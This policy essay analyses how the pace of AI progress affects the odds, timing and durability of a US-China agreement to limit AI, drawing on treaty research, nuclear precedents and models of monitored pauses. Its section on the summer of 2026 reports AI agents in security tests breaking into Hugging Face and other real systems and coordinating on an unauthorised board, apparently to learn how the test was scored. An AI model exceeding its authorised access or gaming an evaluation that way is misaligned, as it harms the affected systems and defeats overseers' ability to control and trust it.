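These are the middles of wide ranges. For the longer period, the forecasters also generously assumed that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. If the rule did delay white-collar automation by 3.5 to 5 months, and that level of automation would otherwise be four years away, the chance of an agreement being signed in time would rise from 50% to between 57% and 59%. After allowing for the chance that serious talks don't happen, the gain is about 3 or 4 percentage points.

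A pause might also make talks more likely. Lifland wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If AI is four years away, raising the chance of serious talks from 40% to 45% would add 2.5 percentage points to the chance of an agreement (0.05 × 50%), about as much as AI arriving three months earlier would take away. A short pause's effect on China could easily matter more than the time it gains. But that effect is uncertain, because China might see a pause by one company as a chance to catch up.

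### Would the agreement have worked?

A drop of 5 percentage points in the chance of a signed agreement matters only if the agreement would have achieved something, and many treaties may not. In 2022 a team led by Steven Hoffman published a review of the statistical research on treaties. They searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies, 82 of which reported enough detail to be combined. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, concludes that only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. The team found no measurable benefit from treaties on security, the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises or the sea.

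Some treaties may even have done harm. Countries that joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had more child labour afterwards. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit, knowing that they will face few consequences for ignoring them.

Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only design choice linked to better results. Poirier, in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, describes enforcement as the possibility of a specific penalty from a court, committee or other legal authority. The team found no such link for complaint procedures, oversight or transparency. Hoffman concludes in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that future treaties without enforcement are unlikely to be worth the effort, except on trade and finance.

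This is discouraging for an AI agreement, because researchers have worked mostly on how to detect violations, and no court could punish the United States or China. Detection would still be necessary, but the other party would have to respond to a violation itself, for example by resuming its own AI development or restricting trade. It is unclear whether such threats work as well as the formal penalties in the review.

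The review is a weak guide to a deal between two countries. It covers only treaties with more than two parties, so it leaves out SALT I, the INF Treaty and New START. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that a lack of measurable benefit can also mean that researchers have not studied a treaty well enough. And countries choose which treaties to join. If governments sign a treaty because they already have a serious problem, its members may do badly even if the treaty helps.

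Two other results are more encouraging. Treaties negotiated in smaller groups seemed to work better, and Poirier told Nautilus that the more effective ones had fewer than about five countries. The effects were also larger around the time of signing than after ratification or entry into force. Poirier thinks negotiations may change what governments do, through public attention and contact between officials. If so, talks would do some good even if advanced AI arrived before they finished. But governments may instead sign when they are already changing their policies, and would have changed them anyway.

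Such questions are hard to settle even for the famous Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the case in its favour. Only North Korea has left the treaty, and no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. Supporters argue that shared information reduces uncertainty about other countries' actions and makes cheating riskier. But statistical studies of the treaty have reached different results, according to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, which examines whether statistics can identify its effect at all. One difficulty is that countries with no interest in nuclear weapons have the least reason to stay out, so members would show more restraint than non-members even if the treaty did nothing.

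Some agreements may be worse than none. In *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, Dodge (2026) examines a century of arms control and argues that the United States has relied on mistaken beliefs, such as the idea that negotiating improves relations with an opponent. According to Dodge, opponents could exploit these beliefs, and the resulting agreements harmed American security. If that is right, AI arriving earlier would sometimes prevent a bad agreement. But Dodge's argument is about one country's security, while an agreement to prevent AI from escaping human control would be meant to protect all its parties.

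Suppose half of all serious talks fail and half of the resulting agreements have the intended effect. Both shares are only guesses. If advanced AI is four years away, an arrival six months earlier would then lower the chance of an agreement that works by about 1.2 percentage points (12.4 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5), and an arrival three months earlier would lower it by about 0.6.

Whether that is a lot depends partly on what else could reduce the danger. Amodei writes that the size of AI's risks depends heavily on the choices of developers and of the societies that govern them. Lifland takes this to mean that the United States could make the risks very small mostly on its own, and disagrees. Lifland thinks making superintelligent AI safe would require many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. Losing the agreement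 would mean losing an extra layer of protection if Amodei is right, but if Lifland is right, no unilateral measure can fully replace it, and a loss of even 1 point is serious.

### Signing too early

A hurried agreement can lock in mistakes. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers whether countries should make long-lasting deals before they understand what AI will bring. The main risk it describes is that countries would make hugely important decisions before they were wise enough, and might later regret their reasoning as well as the result. If AI arrived earlier and governments rushed into a permanent agreement with less thought, the damage could be greater than from having no agreement.

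But some deals are possible only while the outcome is uncertain. In Forethought's example, the United States and China each hold 10 units of resources and each have an even chance of winning complete dominance. The winner would control 10,000 units and the loser would keep 1. Both countries care about the order of magnitude of what they control, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to them as going from 100 to 1,000. The gamble is then worth only as much as a certain 100 units, because

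√(10,000 × 1) = 100

Splitting everything equally would give each country 5,000 units, fifty times as much, so both should prefer the deal.

As one country becomes more likely to win, it has less reason to share. A country with a chance p of winning prefers the equal split as long as

ln 5,000 > p × ln 10,000

This holds until p reaches about 92%. Above that, the stronger country would rather gamble, though it might still accept a split that gives it more than half.

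The example is about sharing future wealth and power, whereas Guest's agreement would limit AI training, but a leading country could become unwilling to accept limits in the same way. The chance to negotiate may therefore end before advanced AI arrives, once one side becomes confident that it will win. If faster AI brings that point forward too, the loss could be larger than in the table. The example also depends on the countries being able to enforce the deal. Forethought considers enforcement the hardest part, since a country about to become dominant has little to fear from sanctions.

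Governments can reduce the risk of locking in a mistake by agreeing for a limited time. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because its members did not know how valuable Antarctica's resources would turn out to be. Forethought suggests that the option of a review may have made the treaty possible. A fixed term could also save time, since Bearce and colleagues found that temporary agreements took half as long to negotiate as the rest. But when the term ends, a country that has become stronger can demand a better deal, and if both sides expect this, they may race to improve their positions before the agreement expires.

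## Would faster AI make governments act sooner?

The figures so far assume that talks begin on the same date however fast AI advances. That may be wrong, because governments often start negotiating after something frightens them, and faster AI progress should bring frightening events sooner. If advanced AI and the start of talks both came six months earlier, diplomats would have just as long to negotiate.

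The objection depends on two assumptions. The first is that alarming events lead to agreements that reduce the danger. The second is that if advanced AI arrives sooner, the alarm also comes sooner by the same amount.

### Cuba

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Miller's *Nuclear Hotlines* (2020) describes how President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had to bargain through diplomatic channels that sometimes delayed messages by many hours. The United States proposed a direct link on 12 December, and the Soviet Union accepted on 5 April 1963. They signed the hotline agreement on 20 June, less than eight months after the crisis.

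A proposal for such a link had already failed in 1958. The agreement required little of either side, because neither had to give up a weapon. The White House (1963) called it "a limited but practical step forward".

The test ban was harder to negotiate. Talks had opened in Geneva on 31 October 1958, according to Burr and Montford's *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003). That summer, scientists from both sides had concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton, and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. But underground tests were hard to tell apart from earthquakes, so the United States wanted inspections on Soviet territory. By the end of 1962 the American government thought eight to ten inspections a year would be enough, and Khrushchev was suggesting two or three.

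The crisis made both governments keener on a treaty, but they still could not agree on inspections. They reached a deal only by leaving underground tests out of the ban, which removed the need for inspections, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The United States had offered this in 1959, 1961 and 1962, but Khrushchev rejected it until the late spring of 1963. The final talks opened in Moscow on 15 July, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed on 5 August. ADST (2016), an oral history project on American diplomacy, attributes the speed of these talks to nearly a decade of earlier deliberation.

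The test ban came nine months after the crisis but almost five years after negotiations began. Sokov thinks it helped that the delegations kept meeting during the deadlock. The treaty also had causes other than the crisis. Kennedy hoped it would put pressure on China's nuclear programme, and his chief negotiator believed that Khrushchev wanted to isolate China. The narrower ban left a large gap, because both countries continued testing underground.

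### Chernobyl and Fukushima

The Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986. On 21 May the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) decided to convene experts to draft two treaties. Experts from 62 countries met on 21 July and agreed on both texts by 15 August, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). One treaty requires a country to warn others about an accident that could spread radiation across borders, and the other sets out how countries can ask for and provide help. The agency's members adopted both on 26 September, five months after the accident.

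The warning treaty took effect on 27 October. Only three countries had to join, and they could do so by signature alone, so there was no need for the usual wait for ratification.

These drafters also had a head start. According to Rautenbach, Tonhauser and Wetherall (2006), governments considered a treaty after the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania but expected it to take too long. They first wrote voluntary guidelines that could serve as material for a later treaty. The agency published these in 1984 and 1985, just before Chernobyl created demand for a treaty.

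A treaty on the safety of the reactors themselves, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, took until June 1994, eight years after Chernobyl. Some governments had wanted it to cover the whole nuclear industry, but it covers only civilian power plants on land. It has no penalties and relies on countries reviewing one another's reports. A limit on AI training would resemble this convention more than the warning treaty, because it would restrict how countries run a valuable industry.

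After the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, Russia and Switzerland proposed making the IAEA's safety standards and reviews compulsory. China, India and the United States refused, according to Hibbs's *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards* (2015). In December 2013 Switzerland suggested a narrower amendment to the safety convention. It would have required new plants to be designed to avoid long-term contamination outside the site, and governments would have used the same aim to identify improvements to existing plants. The United States and other countries with older reactors feared having to close them. On 9 February 2015 the parties concluded that they could not reach consensus and adopted a non-binding declaration, according to the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015).

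| Shock | Result | Time after the shock | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | Hotline agreement | 8 months | Proposal in 1958 |
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | Limited test ban | 9 months | Talks since 1958 |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Voluntary guidelines | 5 to 6 years | Failed draft treaty in the 1960s |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Treaties on warning and assistance | 5 months | Guidelines of 1984 and 1985 |
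| Chernobyl, 1986 | Convention on Nuclear Safety | 8 years | Voluntary safety standards since the 1970s |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Non-binding declaration | Almost 4 years | Existing safety convention |

All the quick agreements drew on earlier work, and none required a major power to give up much. After Fukushima, the parties already had a convention and a one-paragraph amendment to consider, but that was not enough for a quick agreement. The cost to countries with old reactors seems to have mattered more. These are only a few well-known nuclear cases, so they can't show how often a shock leads to an agreement.

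Shocks can also stop talks. By the spring of 1960, the test ban negotiators had left two main issues for their leaders to settle, and a summit was due in Paris in May. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the chance of a deal disappeared. In 2022, after Russia attacked Ukraine, the United States declined to resume arms control meetings that Sokov says had shown modest promise.

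A dangerous incident involving AI may bring Chinese and American officials together if both see it as an accident that could have happened to anyone, but it may end their talks if one side suspects an attack.

### The summer of 2026

Several AI incidents and political responses came close together in 2026:

- **July:** OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored.
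- **28 July:** More than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.
- **30 July to 9 September:** Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) lists further incidents involving models from Google and the Chinese company Moonshot.
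- **Night of 25 to 26 September:** The United States and China announced their channel for AI incidents.
- **29 September:** President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

The accord is voluntary. The companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight, Mascellino reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The accord also includes protections against AI gaining unintended access to computer systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). In December a White House task force gave the companies until the end of the month to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

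None of this slows AI down. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also backed a rapid expansion of data centres on the day of the signing.

There is reasonable evidence that the incidents influenced these measures. Both measures came within three months of the Hugging Face break-in, and a channel for AI incidents and protections against unintended access are natural responses to AI agents breaking into companies. On 14 September, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) attributed AI's place at the top of the summit agenda to concern about catastrophic risks.

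But much of the timing has other explanations. Trump and Xi had already put AI on their agenda in Beijing in May, before the break-in. Governments usually arrange state visits like Xi's months in advance, and the German Marshall Fund described AI as one item on a crowded agenda. ABC News reported that the channel was part of a package with trade measures and a plan for better crisis communication between the two militaries. The two countries had also set up a nuclear hotline in 1998 and one for cyber incidents in 2016, so the idea was familiar. The companies had a commercial reason to sign the accord, because they wanted the president's support for new data centres.

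The incidents probably affected what the leaders agreed on more than when they agreed. If the break-in had happened in June instead of July, Trump and Xi would probably still have announced the channel in September. An incident that happens a month earlier doesn't necessarily bring the response forward by a month.

The incidents also did not resolve the main disagreements. In November Trump still opposed global rules that could constrain AI, and the United States resisted a mandate for binding rules on autonomous weapons. So far, the response resembles the hotline and the Chernobyl warning treaty, which were quick and useful but did not limit the dangerous activity itself. The channel could still be useful without defined thresholds. Washington and Moscow opened their hotline in 1963 but did not sign an agreement specifying some of the situations in which they would use it until 1971.

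### How much of the lost time comes back

The effect of earlier alarm can be added to the calculation based on Guest's forecast. Suppose advanced AI arrives k months earlier, and talks start s × k months earlier as a result. The time lost is then

(1 − s) × k

If s is 0, the talks start when they would have started anyway, and diplomats lose all k months. If s is 1, they lose nothing. Suppose there were going to be four years between the start of talks and the arrival of advanced AI, and AI then comes six months earlier:

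- With s = 0, the chance of signing first falls from 50% to 38%.
- With s = 0.5, diplomats lose three months, and the chance falls to 44%.
- With s = 1, it stays at 50%.

In a uniform shift, the alarming event and advanced AI arrive earlier by the same amount. If governments respond as quickly as before, s is 1 and the objection is right.

In a speed-up, s is smaller. Suppose the alarming event is due in two years and advanced AI in six. If AI then progresses 20% faster, the event comes after 1.67 years (2 ÷ 1.2) and advanced AI after 5 years (6 ÷ 1.2). The event is four months early and advanced AI is twelve months early, so s is a third. The time diplomats have between the two falls by eight months, from four years to 3.3, and the chance of signing in time falls from 50% to 33%.

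| Pace of AI progress | Years from alarm to arrival | Chance of signature first | After allowing for a 40% chance of serious talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4.0 | 50% | 20% |
| 10% faster | 3.6 | 41% | 16% |
| 20% faster | 3.3 | 33% | 13% |
| 50% faster | 2.7 | 17% | 7% |
| Twice as fast | 2.0 | 5% | 2% |

If the faster pace begins now and stays constant, s is the time until the alarm divided by the time until advanced AI, here 2 ÷ 6. If the alarm is already happening, s is 0, because faster progress from now on can't bring it forward. So if the summer of 2026 was the risk awareness moment, diplomats would lose the full k months. The objection applies only if the event that gets governments to negotiate is still to come.

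Faster AI could also help by making governments more willing to negotiate. If progress is 20% faster, the chance of serious talks would have to rise from 40% to 60% to bring the overall chance back to 20%. That is a large rise, but not an absurd one, since a sudden jump in AI's abilities may frighten leaders more than gradual progress would.

Alternatively, frightened governments could negotiate faster. A median negotiation of 3.3 years instead of four would exactly offset the 20% speed-up. But Guest already assumed that fear of a catastrophe would make leaders hurry when he estimated four years, so a shorter estimate would count that fear twice unless it turned out to be stronger than he expected.

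### Alarm can start a race

The calculation assumes that alarm makes governments want limits, but it could also make them want to win. After the United States used atomic bombs in 1945, a UN commission considered proposals including international control of dangerous atomic activities and a Soviet plan to ban atomic weapons. The commission failed to reach agreement in three years, and then the first Soviet test in 1949 signalled an arms race, according to the IAEA's *Years in Review*. By the end of 1952, Britain had tested an atomic bomb and the United States a hydrogen bomb.

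Something similar happened with nuclear testing. The Soviet Union ended a three-year pause in September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, and the two superpowers tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

Trump also treated AI as a race when he first responded to the calls for slower AI development in 2026. "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" he wrote, according to the German Marshall Fund. The incidents can support the case for either slowing down or racing. When agents escape from a test and break into a company, they show that developers don't fully control them, but also that such agents could help a military attack an enemy's networks.

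A race would also make the timing worse. If the alarm that was supposed to start the talks also led governments to spend enough to make AI progress 20% faster from then on, a four-year gap would shrink to 3.3 years, even if the alarm had come on the original date. The chance of an agreement in time would then fall to 33%.

Racing does not rule out an agreement, since the superpowers signed the test ban the year after their burst of testing. Whether faster AI leads to an agreement probably depends largely on what leaders fear. If they fear that AI could escape everyone's control, both countries gain from a limit. If they mainly fear that the other side will get there first, each new advance gives them a reason to speed up.

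### Work that must start before the alarm

A crisis can change what leaders want within weeks, but technical work that takes years would still have to be done. In 1963 the test ban negotiators left out underground explosions because they had no system of checks that both sides accepted. A hurried AI agreement might similarly cover only what inspectors could already check, such as a register of large data centres, and leave out how their chips are used.

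Suppose an agreement needs a secure processor that takes at least two years to develop, and engineers start only after the alarm. If advanced AI arrives four years after the alarm, the processor can protect against violations for the last two years. If AI progresses 20% faster, that period falls to 16 months. If it progresses twice as fast, the processor is finished just as advanced AI arrives. Starting the work two years before the alarm would avoid this delay in all three cases.

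An early, limited shock can prompt this preparation. The Three Mile Island accident led to guidelines, though not a treaty, and governments had those guidelines ready when Chernobyl happened seven years later. The incidents of 2026 could have a similar effect if the United States and China responded by defining a serious AI incident, agreeing on tests and beginning to register chips.

Faster AI would also leave less time for this. If Chernobyl had happened three and a half years after Three Mile Island instead of seven, it would have come in the autumn of 1982. The experts had met that summer to discuss what to write, and the first guidelines were still two years away.

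## Would an agreement reached in time keep working as AI advances?

An agreement that takes effect before advanced AI arrives still has to hold for as long as the danger lasts. Chips and training methods keep improving, so breaking the agreement becomes easier every year. No government has tried to enforce a limit on AI capability yet, so the evidence comes from models, proposals and the record of treaties that had to keep up with other technologies.

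### A pause with a clock

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a three-year pause by two rival countries, one of them six months behind the other. Both stop developing stronger AI but continue safety research and keep building data centres, and their computing power doubles every six months. Gan asks how long the response window would be, meaning the time the leader would have to react if the follower secretly resumed development.

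A follower that restarts makes progress in two ways:

monthly progress = own research + δ × gap to the leader

The second term is what the follower learns or copies from the leader, and δ is 10.6% a month. Copying supplies 81% of the follower's progress at first but less as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to close a six-month gap.

Growing computing power shortens this time. Gan assumes that four times the computing power makes research twice as fast, so each country's research capacity doubles every year. A secret programme that starts in month 24 has four times the capacity of one that starts in month 0 and the same distance to cover, so it catches up in 5.74 months.

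Whether the follower cheats depends on what it expects to gain. Gan gives each outcome a value that combines the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, the country's share of control afterwards and its costs:

- Both countries pause: 2.5 each.
- One secretly advances and the other does not respond: 3.2 for the cheater, 0.6 for the other.
- Both race: 1.0 each.

If the leader discovers the violation in time, it restarts, and the cheater gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of discovery reaches 32%, because 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 ≈ 2.5. If monitoring uncovers a violation at a rate of m per month, the chance of discovery within a window of w months is

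1 − e^(−mw)

This reaches 32% when mw is 0.383, so the countries need m = 0.383/w. Halving the window doubles the monitoring they need.

Monitoring at rate m lowers each country's payoff by 27m. Pausing is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept a rate above 1.5/27, or 0.0556. At that rate, the shortest window that still deters cheating is 6.89 months (0.383 ÷ 0.0556), which Gan calls the critical window.

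| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time in months | Monitoring needed (m) | Value of the agreement after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time reaches the critical window in month 18.9. Monitoring could still deter cheating after that, but it would reduce each country's payoff from the agreement below the 1.0 it would get by racing.

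| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Both countries verifiably do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never, even at the start |

In Gan's model, matched safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe under the agreement from 10% to 6.8%, which makes the agreement more valuable and cheating less tempting. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts for almost the whole pause. A secret programme started after month 31.8 could not catch up before the pause ended.

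Deterrence in this model is fairly weak protection, because a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. A leader that insisted on a 90% chance of discovery would need an m of 0.19 at the start (ln 10 ÷ 12), about three and a half times as much monitoring as the two countries would pay for.

### How far to trust the dates

The dates depend heavily on the assumption that computing power doubles every six months. If it doubled every nine months instead, Gan's equations, refitted for that pace, would give a last date of about month 27. Gan finds that cooperation would end in month 10.9 if the doubling time were three months.

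The countries could also agree to stop adding chips. That would keep the response window long, but the countries would give up the profits from running today's AI for more customers, so the agreement would be worth less to them.

The values that Gan assigns to the outcomes are harder to defend. Gan says that no evidence guides the choice of the main ones, and small changes in the values have large effects. The example assumes that each country would have an equal share of control after a race. If the leader instead expected 55%, the follower would gain less from the pause, and cooperation would end in month 10.8. If the leader expected 60%, cooperation would end in month 2.9.

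How long the agreement lasts also depends on the risk of catastrophe, which in the example is 40% if both countries race. Gan also simulates a race with an 80% risk. At that level the leader would fear a race too much to restart after a violation, and the follower would know it. Six months of safety research would make the threat to restart believable, but cooperation would then last only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. When Gan lowers the risk of a race to 28%, the agreement is worth so little that it ends almost immediately.

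Gan also tests other parts of the calibration. Doubling the time AI takes to go from automating coding to surpassing human experts only moves the result to month 19.1. The similarity of the two countries matters much more. A follower six months behind the leader but with as much computing power would catch up in 4.4 months. That is already shorter than the critical window on the first day, so cooperation could not start unless monitoring became cheaper.

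Gan's assumption that the leader loses its position once the follower draws level probably makes the dates too early. In the same calibration, a leader that waited the full three years and then restarted would still be the first to build AI that surpasses top human experts. Drawing level is decisive only if the follower can use a temporary lead, for example to attack. Other omissions push the dates later. Gan includes the cost of inspections but leaves out false alarms and the military and commercial secrets that inspections might reveal. Even when cooperation is possible, both countries may race because each expects the other to.

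The dates are therefore illustrations. The more reliable finding is that when computing power keeps growing, the time left to respond can shrink even if the gap in AI capability stays steady. A government that tracked only the gap would think it was as safe in month 24 as on the first day.

### Plan A's five-year pause

The AI Futures Project has proposed a much longer pause. Its Plan A scenario, released in July 2026, would delay superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The project's *AI 2040* announcement describes the plan as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart it in 2040. Without the deal, the scenario has superintelligence arriving in 2030.

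A five-year pause is more than three times as long as cooperation lasts in Gan's main example. In an extension of Gan's equations to 60 months, halving the cost of monitoring would make cooperation last until about month 37. For cooperation to last practically the whole five years, monitoring would have to cost about a sixth of Gan's figure.

Plan A would make cheating harder than it is in Gan's model, where the follower can restart its entire research programme in secret. Both countries would move their chips into data centres that the other side inspects. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the scenario, reports an estimate that the two countries could trace 98.5% of existing chips. New chips would go straight from the factory to the inspected sites, so a secret project could not grow as the total number of chips increased. The AI Futures Project calculates that a project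 using the untraced 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

The contrast between 12 months and more than a decade is smaller than it looks. Gan's follower is also weak, since its own research can go only as fast as 1.7% of the leader's computing power allows. A large part of the difference arises because Gan measures the time until the follower catches up with a frozen leader, while the AI Futures Project measures the time until a secret project becomes decisive.

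Two features of Plan A could shorten the response window. It pauses at a much higher level of AI than Gan's example, and in Gan's model research at that level is ten times as fast for the same computing power. It would also publish most AI research so that regulators and outside experts can check it. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the scenario's authors, estimates that under full research transparency, secret projects could use about 38% of all AI progress.

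The plan also relies on building many more chips during the slowdown, which makes verification harder. Suppose a secret project needs 100,000 chips. Inspectors can rule it out by accounting for 99% of the chips when there are 10 million, but they must account for 99.9% when there are 100 million. The countries would also have more money for inspections, though. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the economy in the scenario roughly doubles every year. Gan, by contrast, keeps both the value of the agreement and the price of monitoring fixed.

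Extra chips would be most dangerous if the deal collapsed. *Five counterintuitive insights* calls them "dry tinder", because the United States and China could suddenly use them to race. It proposes putting new American data centres in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada. Neither country could defend data centres so close to its rival, so they would be destroyed when the deal ended. Neither government seems likely to agree to this. *Additional research for Plan A* mentions the alternative of limiting computing power rather than algorithms, which would leave fewer extra chips and be easier to enforce.

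The people who wrote the plan are unsure that the deal would last. One of them puts the chance that it breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years at about 50%. If the risk is the same every year, the chance over a five-year pause is about 29% (1 − √0.5). *Five counterintuitive insights* gives a separate estimate of around 20% that a secret project overtakes the deal or is on track to. On these figures, ordinary political failure is a bigger threat than the one Gan models, though growing computing power makes both worse.

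### How treaties update themselves

In Gan's example, monitoring has to double over the first 24 months. Negotiators can predict that increase, so they could write it into the treaty from the start. For changes they can't predict, the treaty needs a way to revise its rules without another long round of ratification.

Members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers through an "adjustment", which no parliament has to ratify. A member must submit the proposal at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. If the members cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes most of the developing countries and most of the industrialised countries that vote. The decision binds every member, including those that voted against it, and takes effect six months after the UN formally notifies them.

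In June 1990 the members used this procedure to turn the original 50% cut in CFCs into a complete phase-out by 2000. In November 1992 they brought the deadline for industrialised countries forward to 1996. The 1990 adjustment took effect about eight months after the decision, so the whole process, including the notice period, took at least 14 months.

Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which is slower because countries have to ratify it. The 1990 amendment took 25 months to enter into force. The 2016 amendment on hydrofluorocarbons took 26 months, and the United States did not ratify it until 2022. In an AI agreement, lowering a limit on training would be like an adjustment, while covering a new way of building AI that needs few chips would be like an amendment.

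*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a draft AI agreement that would allow much faster changes. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of those above 10²². Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. If waiting would create a security risk, the head of the agreement's technical body could change these limits immediately. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.

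The limits would need frequent changes as training methods improve. At full speed, 16 H100s would need about two years for 10²⁴ operations. If the computing power needed for a given capability falls to a third every year, as the draft assumes, then three years later the same chips could reach the same capability in 27 days. The draft therefore also bans research into better training methods, which would slow this decline if governments could enforce it. A single discovery could still make the limits outdated. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computing power needed sevenfold on its own.

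A separate draft treaty, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has slower procedures for larger changes. A majority of its executive council can change technical definitions without an amendment. Under *Article XIV*, amendments normally need every member's acceptance, but a change that the council recommends to all members passes unless one of them objects within 90 days. The members also meet every three years to review how the treaty is working.

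Gan's dates show which of these procedures would be quick enough. The table gives the latest month in which a member could propose a change and have it take effect before cooperation ends, assuming the pause begins when the treaty takes effect.

| Procedure | Time needed | If cooperation ends in month 18.9 | In month 25.5 | In month 31.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency change in Scher and colleagues' draft | None, but it lapses after 30 days without approval | Any time | Any time | Any time |
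| Council recommendation in *Article XIV* | 3 months | Month 16 | Month 22 | Month 29 |
| Adjustment, as in the Montreal Protocol | 14 months | Month 5 | Month 11 | Month 18 |
| Amendment, as in the Montreal Protocol | 31 months | Too late | Too late | First weeks |
| Review conference every three years | First held in month 36 | Too late | Too late | Too late |

In the main example, an annual meeting with an adjustment procedure would allow one useful revision, and only if somebody proposed it in the first five months. In all three cases, the review conferences would come after cooperation had ended, so they could assess the agreement but could not be the main way of keeping it up to date with AI.

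The quickest procedures depend on the United States and China continuing to agree. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, either country can let an emergency limit lapse. Inspections of suspicious sites also need the approval of both, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. The AI draft partly makes up for the veto by letting both countries use their own intelligence services, and a veto would itself be a warning sign. A rule like the chemical convention's would need a larger council, with members that neither country controls.

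Better procedures also cannot extend an agreement once its members would be better off without it. After month 18.9 in Gan's example, the members could order more monitoring immediately, but they would prefer to leave. The agreement lasts longer only if monitoring becomes cheaper, the response becomes faster or the pause becomes more valuable.

### Less time to make monitoring cheap

Many ways to make monitoring cheaper, such as secure chips and automatic checks on data centres, take years to develop. If advanced AI arrives before these are ready, the pause has to begin with whatever monitoring exists at that point.

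A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose research halves the cost of monitoring every two years, and the cost would reach Gan's baseline of 27 just as the pause was due to begin. The halving time is only a guess. If the pause has to begin k months early, the cost at the start is

27 × 2^(k/24)

If the cost then stays at that level, Gan's model gives these results:

| Pause begins early by | Cost of monitoring | Critical window in months | Last month in which cooperation holds |
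|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 27 | 6.9 | 18.9 |
| 3 months | 29 | 7.5 | About 16 |
| 6 months | 32 | 8.2 | About 14 |
| 12 months | 38 | 9.7 | About 8 |
| 24 months | 54 | 13.8 | Never |

Each month of lost preparation shortens the agreement by nearly a month, and losing two years would prevent it from starting. Research during the pause could recover some of that time, but governments would have to rely on expensive monitoring in the early months.

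The table shows a uniform shift, but a speed-up could do more damage. If AI advances faster because computing power is growing faster, the governments have less time to prepare, and the response window also shrinks faster once the pause begins.

If AI automates coding earlier than expected, the pause could also start at a more dangerous point. In Plan A, the deal begins a year before AI automates coding. One of its authors, in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, thinks secret projects would be much more worrying if the deal began after that point, and that starting well before it would be safer still. If governments reach an agreement on the original date but AI automates coding a year or more sooner, they will have to enforce the agreement against secret projects that already have AI to do much of their research.
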